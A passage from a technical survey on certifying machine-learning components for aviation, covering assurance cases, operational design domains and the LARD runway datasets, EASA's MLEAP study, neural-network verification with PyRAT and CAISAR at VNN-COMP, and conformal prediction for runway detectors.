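| Argument | The claim holds if the test approaches resemble those in service, the model on the aircraft performs well enough on them, and the camera switches itself off outside the ODD. |
| Evidence | 3,000 independent test approaches without a misleading box, a comparison of the model before and after conversion, and tests of the automatic switch-off in fog and at night. |
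| Remaining doubt | The test flights used 40 airports, but airlines will fly to 200, and some of those have approach lights that appear nowhere in the data. |

The authority could respond to the doubt in the last row by limiting the camera to the 40 airports, asking for more flights, or accepting the doubt because two pilots can see the runway. A list of completed objectives might have hidden the problem, since every test in the table passed. An assurance case can also mislead, because its writers usually want approval and may not think of the doubt that matters most.

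*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* presents structured arguments for ACAS Xu, which is an easier case than the camera because it has lookup tables to compare against. The argument for the camera depends on a claim about resemblance that nobody can fully check.

*MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military flying, also warns that AI can bring risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. It adds that the regulator cannot yet prescribe a solution without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the surrounding system to contain the component's errors.

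### Has a learned component been certified?

No authority appears to have certified a learned component for a safety-critical function in civil aviation. The American pilots' association AOPA wrote in October 2025 that none had yet done so, and no approval seems to have become public since. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* likewise describes AI as supporting airline operations, while safety-critical roles remain a separate engineering challenge.

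The best-documented candidate is Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to spot other aircraft and warn the pilot. Its target is software level C. Daedalean once planned to have both this detector and a visual landing aid certified at level C in 2023, then to reach level B in 2024 for a system that lands the aircraft in an emergency. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* reported that EASA and the FAA had completed two of four audits of the detector and that certification should follow by the end of the year. Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that the defence company Destinus had completed its $225 million purchase of Daedalean.

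EASA was also optimistic. Guillaume Soudain, who runs its AI programme, said in October 2024 that the agency's framework made it possible to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The delay does not prove that the method fails. Daedalean's chief executive told AOPA that nobody had begun a practical test of the new concepts before his company's project, and the first applicant has to settle questions with two authorities that later applicants may be able to skip.

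Even if the detector passes, its approval will be a fairly easy test, because the pilots can still look out of the window. Daedalean's emergency landing system would be much closer to the camera that flies the aircraft, but at level B it would be too critical for the first issue of ED-324.

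## How are operating conditions and data requirements specified?

The claim in the sample assurance case for the runway camera applied only within an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions that the maker's evidence covers. The idea comes from the car industry, which needed to specify the roads and times of day in which an automated driving function could operate. EASA applies it to the learned component. As Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, EASA also wants the ODD to guide how developers select, collect and prepare their data. The ODD therefore determines both when the operator can use the camera and which pictures the developers need.

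A public example for runway cameras is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), an open dataset of runway images that engineers at Airbus, Scalian, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry released in 2023. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LARD* that they knew of no earlier image dataset of runways seen from the front of an aircraft.

### From a landing to a set of images

One way to build an ODD is from the top down, starting with how the aircraft will operate. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, did this for LARD. They started with the approach cone, the region of sky that an aircraft normally occupies on its way down to a runway. Three numbers say where the aircraft is, and three more say how far it is turned (yaw), tilted nose up or down (pitch) and banked (roll). A second version of the dataset, which Bougacha,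 Delhomme and colleagues (2026) describe in *LARD 2.0*, changed most of the ranges:

| Parameter | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the ground | 150 to 5,560 m from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the start of the runway |
| Angle of descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from centreline | up to 4° | up to 3° |
| Yaw | up to 10° either way | up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in |
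| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | up to 10° either way | up to 30° far out, 10° close in |

At the far end of the 2023 cone, an aircraft can be up to 389 metres to either side of the centreline and between 213 and 369 metres above the runway. At the near end, it can be up to about 10 metres to either side.

The network receives pixels, so Cappi and colleagues then had to translate the cone into properties of images. Camera geometry determines where the runway's corners can appear in the image. Weather is harder to translate, because a term such as "mist" has to become a range of contrast and brightness, and someone has to justify that range.

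The first LARD includes only runways with a "piano", the row of painted stripes at the start. The whole runway must be visible, and the aircraft must be in the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. The images show only clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, the tool that produced them, could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. Cappi and colleagues therefore removed bad weather and night from the ODD of the whole landing system. A fair-weather system could still be useful, since most accidents to non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing in good weather, according to Ducoffe and colleagues.

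Ducoffe and colleagues set the parameters for each image by adding normally distributed noise to the middle of each range. This resembles real approaches, but it puts few images in the corners of the cone, where several parameters are extreme at once. They made about 450 images per runway because thousands would include many near-duplicates and a few dozen would miss unusual positions. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports.

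Bougacha and colleagues later judged some of the sampled positions unrealistic for a landing. They also pointed out that the first version of LARD excluded airports with two or more runways, which handle 80% of commercial traffic. LARD 2.0 covers 260 of the world's 300 busiest airports (the other 40 had poor imagery) and samples positions evenly across each range. It still includes only good weather and runways with "piano key" threshold markings.

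### Starting from the data

Engineers can also work from the bottom up, starting with what the component's input could contain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the data that a learned function may receive in operation into categories, then uses them to determine how the data would affect the surrounding system and how designers should respond. The draft aviation standard ED-324 has a similar list for unusual data, including outliers, edge cases and novelties.

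A DEEL group from Safran, Thales, SNCF and Continental tried to specify the operating conditions for a camera that reads railway signals. The written requirement said that the camera must work day and night, which gives light level as a parameter, but it didn't mention the phase of the moon. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, therefore suggest following the light from the signal to the sensor and listing everything that could change the image on the way. The list includes rain, the tilt of the track and the vibration of the camera. They warn against relying only on what train drivers notice, because temperature doesn't affect how a driver reads a signal but might affect a learned component.

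The top-down ODD may not match the dataset. If the ODD includes rain but the dataset has no pictures of it, the developers must either find some or take rain out of the ODD.

### Counting coverage

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, write that EASA's guidance requires developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD, and that existing methods struggle to do this when there are many parameters. For example, dividing each of LARD's six parameters into five bins gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so the 14,433 training images are too few to include one for each combination.

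The operating conditions can also include sun height, haze, runway surface and dirt on the lens. Ten parameters with five bins each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, cells. LARD 2.0 has around 110,000 images, which can cover at most 1.1% of them. Random sampling would take about 163 million images to put at least one in every cell. One image also gives very little information about a failure rate. If the limit of one missed runway in 10,000 applied to each cell separately, every cell would need the 30,000 independent images calculated earlier, or about 290 billion in all.

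Software testers have long used pairwise coverage to get round this problem. It requires only that every value of one parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. The ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations in total. Each image covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover them all. But a detector might work with any one or two of low sun, a wet runway and haze, yet fail when all three occur together. There are 15,000 three-way combinations, and 40 images can include at most a third of them. Pairwise coverage is a good way to find gaps in a dataset, but it doesn't estimate how often the camera will fail.

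Developers can instead collect more images of conditions where errors are likely or dangerous. The average test score then no longer reflects performance in normal service. Suppose glare affects 1% of approaches but 20% of the test images, and the detector misses one runway in 100 in glare and one in 10,000 otherwise. The miss rate on the test set would be about 0.2%, ten times the rate in service. Developers can correct for this if they know that glare affects 1% of approaches. They also have to decide in advance which conditions are risky, and they may be wrong.

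Once someone has located a runway's corners, LARD's generator can automatically label any number of synthetic images of that runway. But extra images of the same runway add little information about features that depend on the place, such as worn paint or the surrounding fields. For those features, the 14,433 training images are closer to 32 samples, one per runway. Synthetic images are also only useful as evidence if they resemble what the real camera will capture.

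### Data quality requirements

A data quality requirement (DQR) is a checkable condition that a dataset must meet. DEEL's certification workgroup collected about 50 general recommendations in a *Dataset Definition Standard* (DDS; Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021). Picard and colleagues explain that developers use it by turning the recommendations and the system's needs into requirements for their own dataset, then writing a procedure for checking each one. They should do this before collecting any data, because a check may need information that nobody would otherwise record, such as the time and GPS position of each picture.

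**Completeness** means that the dataset covers the whole ODD. The basic test is to sort the images into bins and check for empty bins. Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions in LARD and found that the training images span the whole cone. However, they found few images with the runway large in the frame, and recommended investigating this because it could affect the detector close to landing. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) describes a drone-detection dataset that did not cover the ODD and was biased in its backgrounds and in where the drone appeared in the image.

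**Representativeness** also requires the values to occur in the specified proportions. For the railway camera, Picard and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the sun's height from each picture's time and GPS position. It rejects the dataset if any category's share differs from the specified share by more than 10%. Cappi and colleagues compared LARD's training set with its test set and found similar distributions. But they assumed that the test set accurately represented the ODD, so the comparison cannot show that either set resembles real landings. Recorded flight paths would be a better reference, and LARD 2.0's generator can accept them.

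**Label accuracy** in synthetic images depends on the runway coordinates, because a program makes the labels by projecting the runway's known corners into each picture. Cappi and colleagues consider that this satisfies the requirement. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues took coordinates from an open database of the world's runways and found that the corners were usually off by a few metres. The same coordinates could also land in slightly different places in different simulators. In a LARD 2.0 image, an error of three metres shifts the label by less than half a pixel from 6,000 metres away, but by nine or ten pixels from 280 metres. To correct the coordinates, they took a picture from directly above each runway end in every simulator, trained a detector to find the piano (the stripes at the runway threshold), and used its results to calculate new coordinates for each simulator.

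**Independence** means that nothing in the test set duplicates or nearly duplicates the training data. Evaluators can check this by comparing the airports in the two sets and searching for near-identical frames. LARD's synthetic test images come from 40 airports that do not appear in training, and LARD 2.0 reserves half of its airports for testing.

### What the MLEAP study found

EASA wanted to know whether any existing tools could turn these checks into evidence for approval. The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. Three French organisations carried it out: Airbus Protect, the national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells software for analysing neural networks.

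In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. They reviewed over 80 references and tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding drone collisions with the ACAS Xu system.

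Galibert and colleagues found almost no tools designed to measure completeness or representativeness. They explain that an objective measurement would require knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data are supposed to represent. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as how evenly the values are spread or how similar the samples are to one another. None of the methods could isolate even a few of the fifteen factors, and all of them needed an expert to interpret the results. The methods gave no useful results on speech.

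MLEAP also tested mathematical bounds on how much worse a model may do on new data. The bounds were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep networks, the kind usually used to process images.

Galibert and colleagues call the results encouraging because the methods help experts structure their assessment. They recommend combining several methods, using the ODD to plan the data and then the trained model's errors to improve that data. The advice is sensible, but EASA had hoped for "concrete means of compliance", and the study did not produce a numerical measure of data quality for which an authority could set a limit. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the agency used early findings in its 2024 concept paper and planned to use the rest in its rulemaking.

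### Synthetic and real runways

LARD includes 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings at 36 airports. Ducoffe and colleagues proposed measuring the gap between synthetic and real images by training a detector on synthetic images of five runways and testing it on real images of the same five, but they did not publish any scores. Cappi and colleagues left the comparison between synthetic and real images to future work, and wrote that a clear method for judging models trained only on synthetic data "has yet to be written".

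The 103 frames are too few to show that a detector meets the example camera requirement of 0.01%. If a detector found the runway in every frame, the result would only support a miss rate below about 3% at 95% confidence. That limit rises to about 8% if each runway is counted once, because the frames show only 38 runways.

LARD 2.0 measures a related gap between sources of synthetic images. Bougacha and colleagues generated images with three map services (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator). They trained eleven detectors on different mixtures of these images and tested each one on all five sources. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources. Training on either Bing Maps or ArcGIS, which both lay flat satellite pictures over the ground, transferred well to the other but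 less well to the 3D sources. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score.

A real camera is effectively a sixth source, with its own lens, sensor and perhaps a dirty window in front. The X-Plane result suggests that a detector could lose a lot of accuracy on real images, and the best average score suggests that mixing sources might reduce the loss. Bougacha and colleagues tested neither possibility, because all their test images were synthetic. They cite YOLO-RWY, a runway detector whose developers reported gains over other detectors on LARD's real images, but those gains don't measure how much accuracy is lost between synthetic and real images. Other researchers have used LARD to study attacks, explanation methods and, in the 2025 paper on conformal prediction, statistical guarantees.

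### Factors that nobody listed

The main objection to specifying conditions this way is that an ODD contains only the factors its authors thought of. A dataset can fill every bin and still lack an important factor because nobody made a bin for it. Testing may not reveal the gap either. An unlisted condition that occurs on one approach in 10,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in 3,000 test approaches.

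The usual reply is that developers can monitor the component and revise the ODD. Cappi and colleagues suggest a way to start before the component enters service. They sort the features of a scene by how much they should influence a runway detector. The shape of the runway is essential, a control tower may help, and nearby mountains should make no difference. If an explanation method shows that the detector relies on mountains, the developers know they have to change the data or the training. If the detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, they can add cars and road signs to a list of features that rule a runway out. During this work, Cappi and colleagues also identified tyre marks as a clue to a runway's location, which they had not originally considered.

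Monitoring in service is harder, partly because a detector does not stop working at the edge of its ODD. Bougacha and colleagues trained one only on runways whose approach cone contained the aircraft, but it still found 4,632 of 8,178 runways when the aircraft was somewhat outside the cone. A confident box on the pilot's display is therefore not enough to establish that the camera is within its ODD, which has to be checked separately. GPS can be used to check the aircraft's position and a clock to check for daylight, but no instrument checks for a factor that nobody listed. Software that flags unusual images might catch some of these cases.

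Revision also depends on someone noticing the problem. LARD's approach cone took three years to revise, but the delay did no harm because no aircraft relied on the cone. If a camera system only draws a box for two pilots, they may see that the box is wrong, land safely and report it, and the developers can add the missing condition. An accident could be the first sign of a missing condition if the system lands the aircraft by itself.

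## Can a neural network's behaviour be proved?

A runway detector can pass every test and still fail on an image between two of the test images. Formal verification addresses this problem by proving mathematically that a model satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, including untested ones. In 2019 the CEA's List institute began work on PyRAT, a tool that attempts such proofs for neural networks.

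To prove that a network N behaves acceptably on a set X of inputs, one defines a set Y of acceptable outputs and shows that every input in X gives an output in Y, written N(X) ⊆ Y. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the drone and an approaching aircraft, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has only 300 units and about 13,000 weights.

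*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example of a property. If the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. Each of the five inputs has a range, so the input set X is a five-dimensional box, and no test campaign could try every point in it.

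### Bounding the output

Most of these networks are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)). Finding N(X) exactly for such a network is an NP-complete problem, so the known methods can take exponentially longer as the network grows. PyRAT instead uses abstract interpretation to compute a simpler set that is certain to contain N(X). If that set fits inside Y, so does N(X), and the property is proved.

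The simplest version keeps an interval for each quantity. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1.5. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU gives a result in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic gives this loose bound because it treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x.

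One remedy is to split the inputs at 0. If x is in [−1, 0], the first term is 0 and the second is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1]. If x is in [0, 1], the first term is in [0, 1] and the second is 0, so y is also in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every input, which proves that y never exceeds 1.

Another remedy is to use zonotopes, which keep track of shared dependencies. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Here x is simply an unknown, ε. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) always lies between ½x and ½x + ½, so we can write:

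ReLU(x) = ½ε + ¼ + ¼ε₁

ReLU(−x) = −½ε + ¼ + ¼ε₂

The new unknowns ε₁ and ε₂ stand for the error of approximating a bent line with a straight one. When we add the two expressions, the terms in the original unknown ε cancel and leave ½ + ¼ε₁ + ¼ε₂, which lies in [0, 1]. This proves the property without splitting.

Real networks are harder to analyse because every unit whose input could be positive or negative adds another error term, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. PyRAT therefore combines zonotopes with branch and bound, which splits the problem, analyses each part, and splits again wherever the result is inconclusive. It can split the range of an input, as above, or split on a unit, treating negative and positive inputs to that unit as separate cases. Within each case, the unit's output is a linear function of its input, so the unit adds no error.

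Lemesle and colleagues tried the variants on 186 ACAS Xu problems. Plain zonotopes proved 4 properties, and zonotopes with extra linear constraints proved 42. With input splitting added, the constrained version proved 138, found counterexamples to 47 and left one undecided, all in 49 minutes. The counterexamples are also useful, because each is a specific situation in which a network breaks its rule.

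Splitting on units proved only 83, because ACAS Xu has far more units than inputs. Input splitting is hopeless for images. Halving each input once makes 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits, for the 3,072 inputs of a 32 × 32 colour picture.

### Soundness and rounding

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches an answer given unlimited time. PyRAT's method is sound because the computed set is never too small. With branch and bound it is also complete for ReLU networks, since splitting on every undecided unit eventually makes the calculation exact. But n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases, so in practice the verifier may time out. A certifier can accept a timeout, which only means that the evidence has to come from elsewhere, but an unsound answer could put a dangerous network into service.

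All this reasoning assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a proof that the sum is at most 0.3 would not hold for the program. PyRAT can protect its own calculation from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but only on a conventional processor, not on the graphics processors it uses for large networks.

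The aircraft's computer also rounds, possibly in a different way. ANITI's *THEME 6* (2020) points out that the total error can depend on the hardware, the precision used in training and in service, and the algorithm chosen for each operation. A proof about the mathematical network therefore needs a safety margin larger than these errors, or a separate proof about the version on the aircraft. ANITI planned a doctoral project with Atos on these errors.

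### PyRAT in competition

Researchers compare verifiers at VNN-COMP, a yearly contest that began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024, according to Lemesle and colleagues. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it came third again in 2025.

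The latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. PyRAT came third of thirteen tools in the main track, scoring 1,813.6 points and solving 2,679 of the 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won with 2,344.0 points and solved 3,164 problems. It has won every year since 2021. PyRAT was also third in the extended track, which contains the problems that fewer teams voted to include.

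Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or missing its counterexample. The winner gave one and PyRAT gave none. PyRAT's result is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. If a tool wrongly declares a property proved, the organisers usually find out only when another tool produces a counterexample. Some problems now contain hidden counterexamples to catch such mistakes, and Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of two tools judged correct on a benchmark of this kind.

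Rounding also complicates the scoring. Earlier contests allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. From 2026, the input must meet the conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but the organisers no longer use it to penalise a tool that proved the property.

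Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, came second in 2026, also with no recorded incorrect answers. Certifiers have long had to ask why anyone should trust the verifier, and tools made this way make the question more pressing. PyRAT's code is closed, although academics can get a free licence to use it, and few inspectors could check a verifier line by line anyway. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An authority would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much smaller than the verifier.

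### One specification, several provers

Until such proofs are common, running several independent tools on the same question is a reasonable substitute. CEA-List built the CAISAR platform for this. Engineers write a property once, in the WhyML language, and CAISAR translates it for any of nine verification tools, including PyRAT and α,β-CROWN. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say in *The CAISAR Platform* that companies have used it on confidential cases, and they list Confiance.ai among its industrial uses.

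The platform also addresses what Alberti and colleagues call the "embedding gap", the difference between the property an expert wrote and the one a tool checks. The ACAS Xu networks use rescaled values instead of feet or the original scores. Engineers rescale each quantity by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range. For the scores, the mean is about 7.52 and the range about 373.95, so the limit of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 7.52) / 373.95 ≈ 3.991. An aviation expert can judge whether 1,500 is the right limit, but would have trouble spotting a mistake in 3.991. With CAISAR, the expert writes the original number and the rescaling formula, and CAISAR adds the rescaling to the network before the proof starts.

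Alberti and colleagues ran one example of each of the ten ACAS Xu properties. PyRAT proved six in the usual rescaled form but only two in the readable form, and timed out on the rest.

The comparison between tools was more successful. PyRAT, nnenum and Marabou all proved property 10, but the Python version of Marabou returned a counterexample. Alberti and colleagues suspect that rounding caused this, since CAISAR writes numbers in double precision and the networks use single precision. They also found an inconsistency between the two versions of Marabou and reported it to the developers. A certifier who used only one tool would not have seen the disagreement. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence, though, if CAISAR gives them all the same faulty translation.

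CAISAR can also express properties that involve two networks, such as a requirement that their outputs stay within 0.125 of each other for every permitted input. A manufacturer needs to show something close to this after converting a trained model for the aircraft's processor. None of the tools proved or refuted this property in time. The contest's own specification format could not express such properties until a new version came out in 2026, so tool developers had little reason to work on them before then.

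### Keeping the table where the proof fails

For ACAS Xu, engineers from Airbus, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry found a use for proofs that cover only part of the input range. The networks are a compressed copy of lookup tables that take up 4 gigabytes according to Pagetti, or 2 according to other accounts. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores how to compress the tables without making the system less safe.

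The engineers divide the input range into small boxes and look up the advisories that the table gives in each one. They then try to prove that the network's advisory is always among them:

N(box) ⊆ LUT(box)

The drone can use the network in the boxes where the proof succeeds, and the system keeps and uses the original table for the rest. If the proof failed in 5% of the boxes, and the table's entries were spread evenly across all the boxes, the drone would have to carry a twentieth of the table, about 200 megabytes.

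This design is attractive because an inconclusive proof uses some extra memory but doesn't reduce safety. PyRAT may fail on a box because the network is wrong there or because the approximation was too loose, and the engineers don't have to find out which. In a later collaboration with Airbus, the CEA team applied PyRAT to versions of the networks that store numbers as 8-bit integers. Integer arithmetic leaves fewer rounding errors to account for. Airbus used the results in a proposed certification approach based on the draft standard ED-324.

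However, a network proved to match the table also has the table's weaknesses. Perotto (2024), in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, points out that the table divides continuous positions and speeds into artificial steps and considers only one intruder, while a drone may meet several.

CEA-List has also examined ACAS Xu with AIMOS, a testing tool developed in Confiance.ai. If the drone should turn right when an aircraft approaches from the left, it should turn left in the mirror-image situation. AIMOS generates pairs of mirrored situations and counts how often the advisories match. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, 42 of the 45 networks were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60 to 70% stable.

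These figures come from testing, so even a score of 100% would not rule out a mismatch among pairs that AIMOS did not try. A match also does not show that either advisory is safe, since the network could advise a wrong turn in both situations. But when a property is already known to fail sometimes, the rate AIMOS gives is more useful than an attempted proof. AIMOS also needs no access to the network's internal calculations and works on much larger models. CEA-List also used it to compare how well Renault's weld inspection networks handled blurred and badly exposed photographs.

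### Larger networks and harder questions

Proof works best on small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. Besides ACAS Xu, the CEA team verified a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms, working for the energy company Technip Energies. The network has seven inputs and three hidden layers of 25 units. PyRAT proved all four safety properties that engineers had defined. An exact method took about six seconds, while branch and bound took at least 95. The ACAS Xu networks are still tiny, but the same exact method proved only 22 of the 186 properties before time ran out.

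Networks that classify images are much harder to verify. Lemesle and colleagues tested PyRAT on 100 properties of a network with 2.5 million parameters that classifies images of 32 × 32 pixels. Its best method proved 32 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left 56 undecided. The experiment ran on a graphics processor, so the 32 proofs are not protected against rounding errors. The researchers add that an image of 224 × 224 pixels can count as small in industry.

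The properties themselves are also weaker. Engineers can write "the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away" as a condition on the input, but nobody has a formula for "there is a runway in this image". In 2020 ANITI listed the lack of formal specifications and properties, along with the size of the systems, as the main obstacles. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and show that the answer stays the same for every image x′ close to it:

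‖x₀ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε

With ε = 2/255, each colour value can change by up to two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An enormous number of images fall within this range of a test image, but they all look the same to a person. The image from the next approach to an airport will differ from every test image by far more than this. Even if engineers prove robustness around 90% of their test images, they still have to argue statistically that the test images resemble those in service. If the network gets a test image wrong, a proof of robustness around that image would only show that the network makes the same error on all the images within range.

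Some researchers define the neighbourhood by a physical change. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns a robot's camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre either way. The runway camera moves about seven metres between frames at landing speed, so covering the path between two frames with neighbourhoods of that size would take about 360,000 separate proofs, for one runway in one kind of weather. The problems use small movements so that they stay manageable, and current tools may be able to handle larger ones.

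### Attempts to close the gap

One response is to train networks that are easier to verify. In Confiance.ai, researchers used this approach on a dataset of 224 × 224 images. The resulting models were 95% accurate, and PyRAT proved that more than 90% of the test images were robust to small changes. This is the best evidence that the method can reach industrial image sizes, though only for local robustness.

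Training for verification does not always work so well. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained with a recent method on standard collections of small images. With up to 1,000 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN could not decide 2,994 of 60,000 problems, including 14% of those for one network. Accuracy also suffered. When the permitted change was 8/255, the networks correctly classified about 57% of the images in the ten-class collection, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for only about 35%.

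Faster tools, which use graphics processors to analyse many branches at once, have helped. The 2026 contest included object detectors and transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. But the transformers that classified images had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the YOLO object detector received images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The property to be proved for the detector was, however, close to what a runway camera needs, namely that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image.

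Even with faster verification, engineers still have to define a runway. Terrier describes a possible way round this problem, which is to use the simulator that helped develop the system as its specification too. A simulator g turns a description s of a scene into an image, and s records whether there is a runway and where it is. Engineers could then try to prove that the network gives the right answer for the image g(s) for every s in the operational design domain. The inputs to the proof would be distance, angle and light instead of thousands of pixels, and the property to be proved would concern runways.

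A set of problems in VNN-COMP applies a similar idea to cars. It joins a network that generates road images to one that evaluates them. The combined network has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. Having so few inputs makes it easier to state what must be proved, but any proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The same limit would apply to a runway camera, since real images can differ from synthetic ones.

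## What does conformal prediction guarantee?

Engineers who cannot prove that a detector is right can still measure how large its errors tend to be and allow for them. In conformal prediction, they widen each of the model's answers enough to contain the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the method as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. It is therefore no harder to apply to a network with millions of weights than to a tiny one, which makes it attractive for camera-based systems. Researchers in the DEEL project have tried it for detecting railway signals and runways.

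### The split conformal algorithm

Suppose a detector draws a box around the runway, and the next piece of software needs a box that contains the whole runway. The engineers first choose a nonconformity score, a number that measures how wrong an answer was. For a box, they can use the largest distance by which the true runway sticks out on any side. If it sticks out 6 pixels on the left and 3 on the right, the score is 6, and a margin of 6 pixels all round would have been enough. DEEL's studies use the "split" version of conformal prediction, which has four steps:

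1. Set aside n labelled images that played no part in training. These are the calibration images.
2. Run the finished detector on them and calculate each score.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, keep every answer whose score would be at most q. For the runway, this means enlarging the detector's box by q pixels on every side.

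Write C(X) for the answers kept for image X, and Y for the true answer. The theorem is:

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal. Otherwise, the theorem assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image together would not change their joint probability. Independent images from the same source satisfy this assumption.

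With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, and the theorem guarantees average coverage between 90% and 91%. If the images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls in one of the first 90 places with probability 90/100, so average coverage here is exactly 90%.

DEEL's PUNCC library carries out these steps for existing models. Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux (2023) designed it to work with models from different machine-learning libraries, and users can supply their own scores and methods for dividing the data. DEEL also includes ready-made procedures for enlarging boxes and for flagging unusual inputs while limiting the rate of false alarms.

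### One calibration set and one image

The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the procedure, each with 99 fresh calibration images and a new test image. A manufacturer would calibrate once and use the same margin on every flight. If the 99 images happened to be easy, the margin would stay too small.

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, and *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof of how much. The proof replaces each score with the proportion of future scores below it, which turns the calibration scores into random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration images, the coverage of the chosen threshold is the 90th smallest of these numbers. It follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give less than 90%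 coverage, and 6% give less than 85%. With 999 images, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. These figures assume that the images are independent. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), coverage may follow a different distribution if the images depend on one another or conditions change.

A manufacturer can allow for an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold, which makes the boxes larger. Taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives about 97% confidence that this particular margin covers at least 90% of future images.

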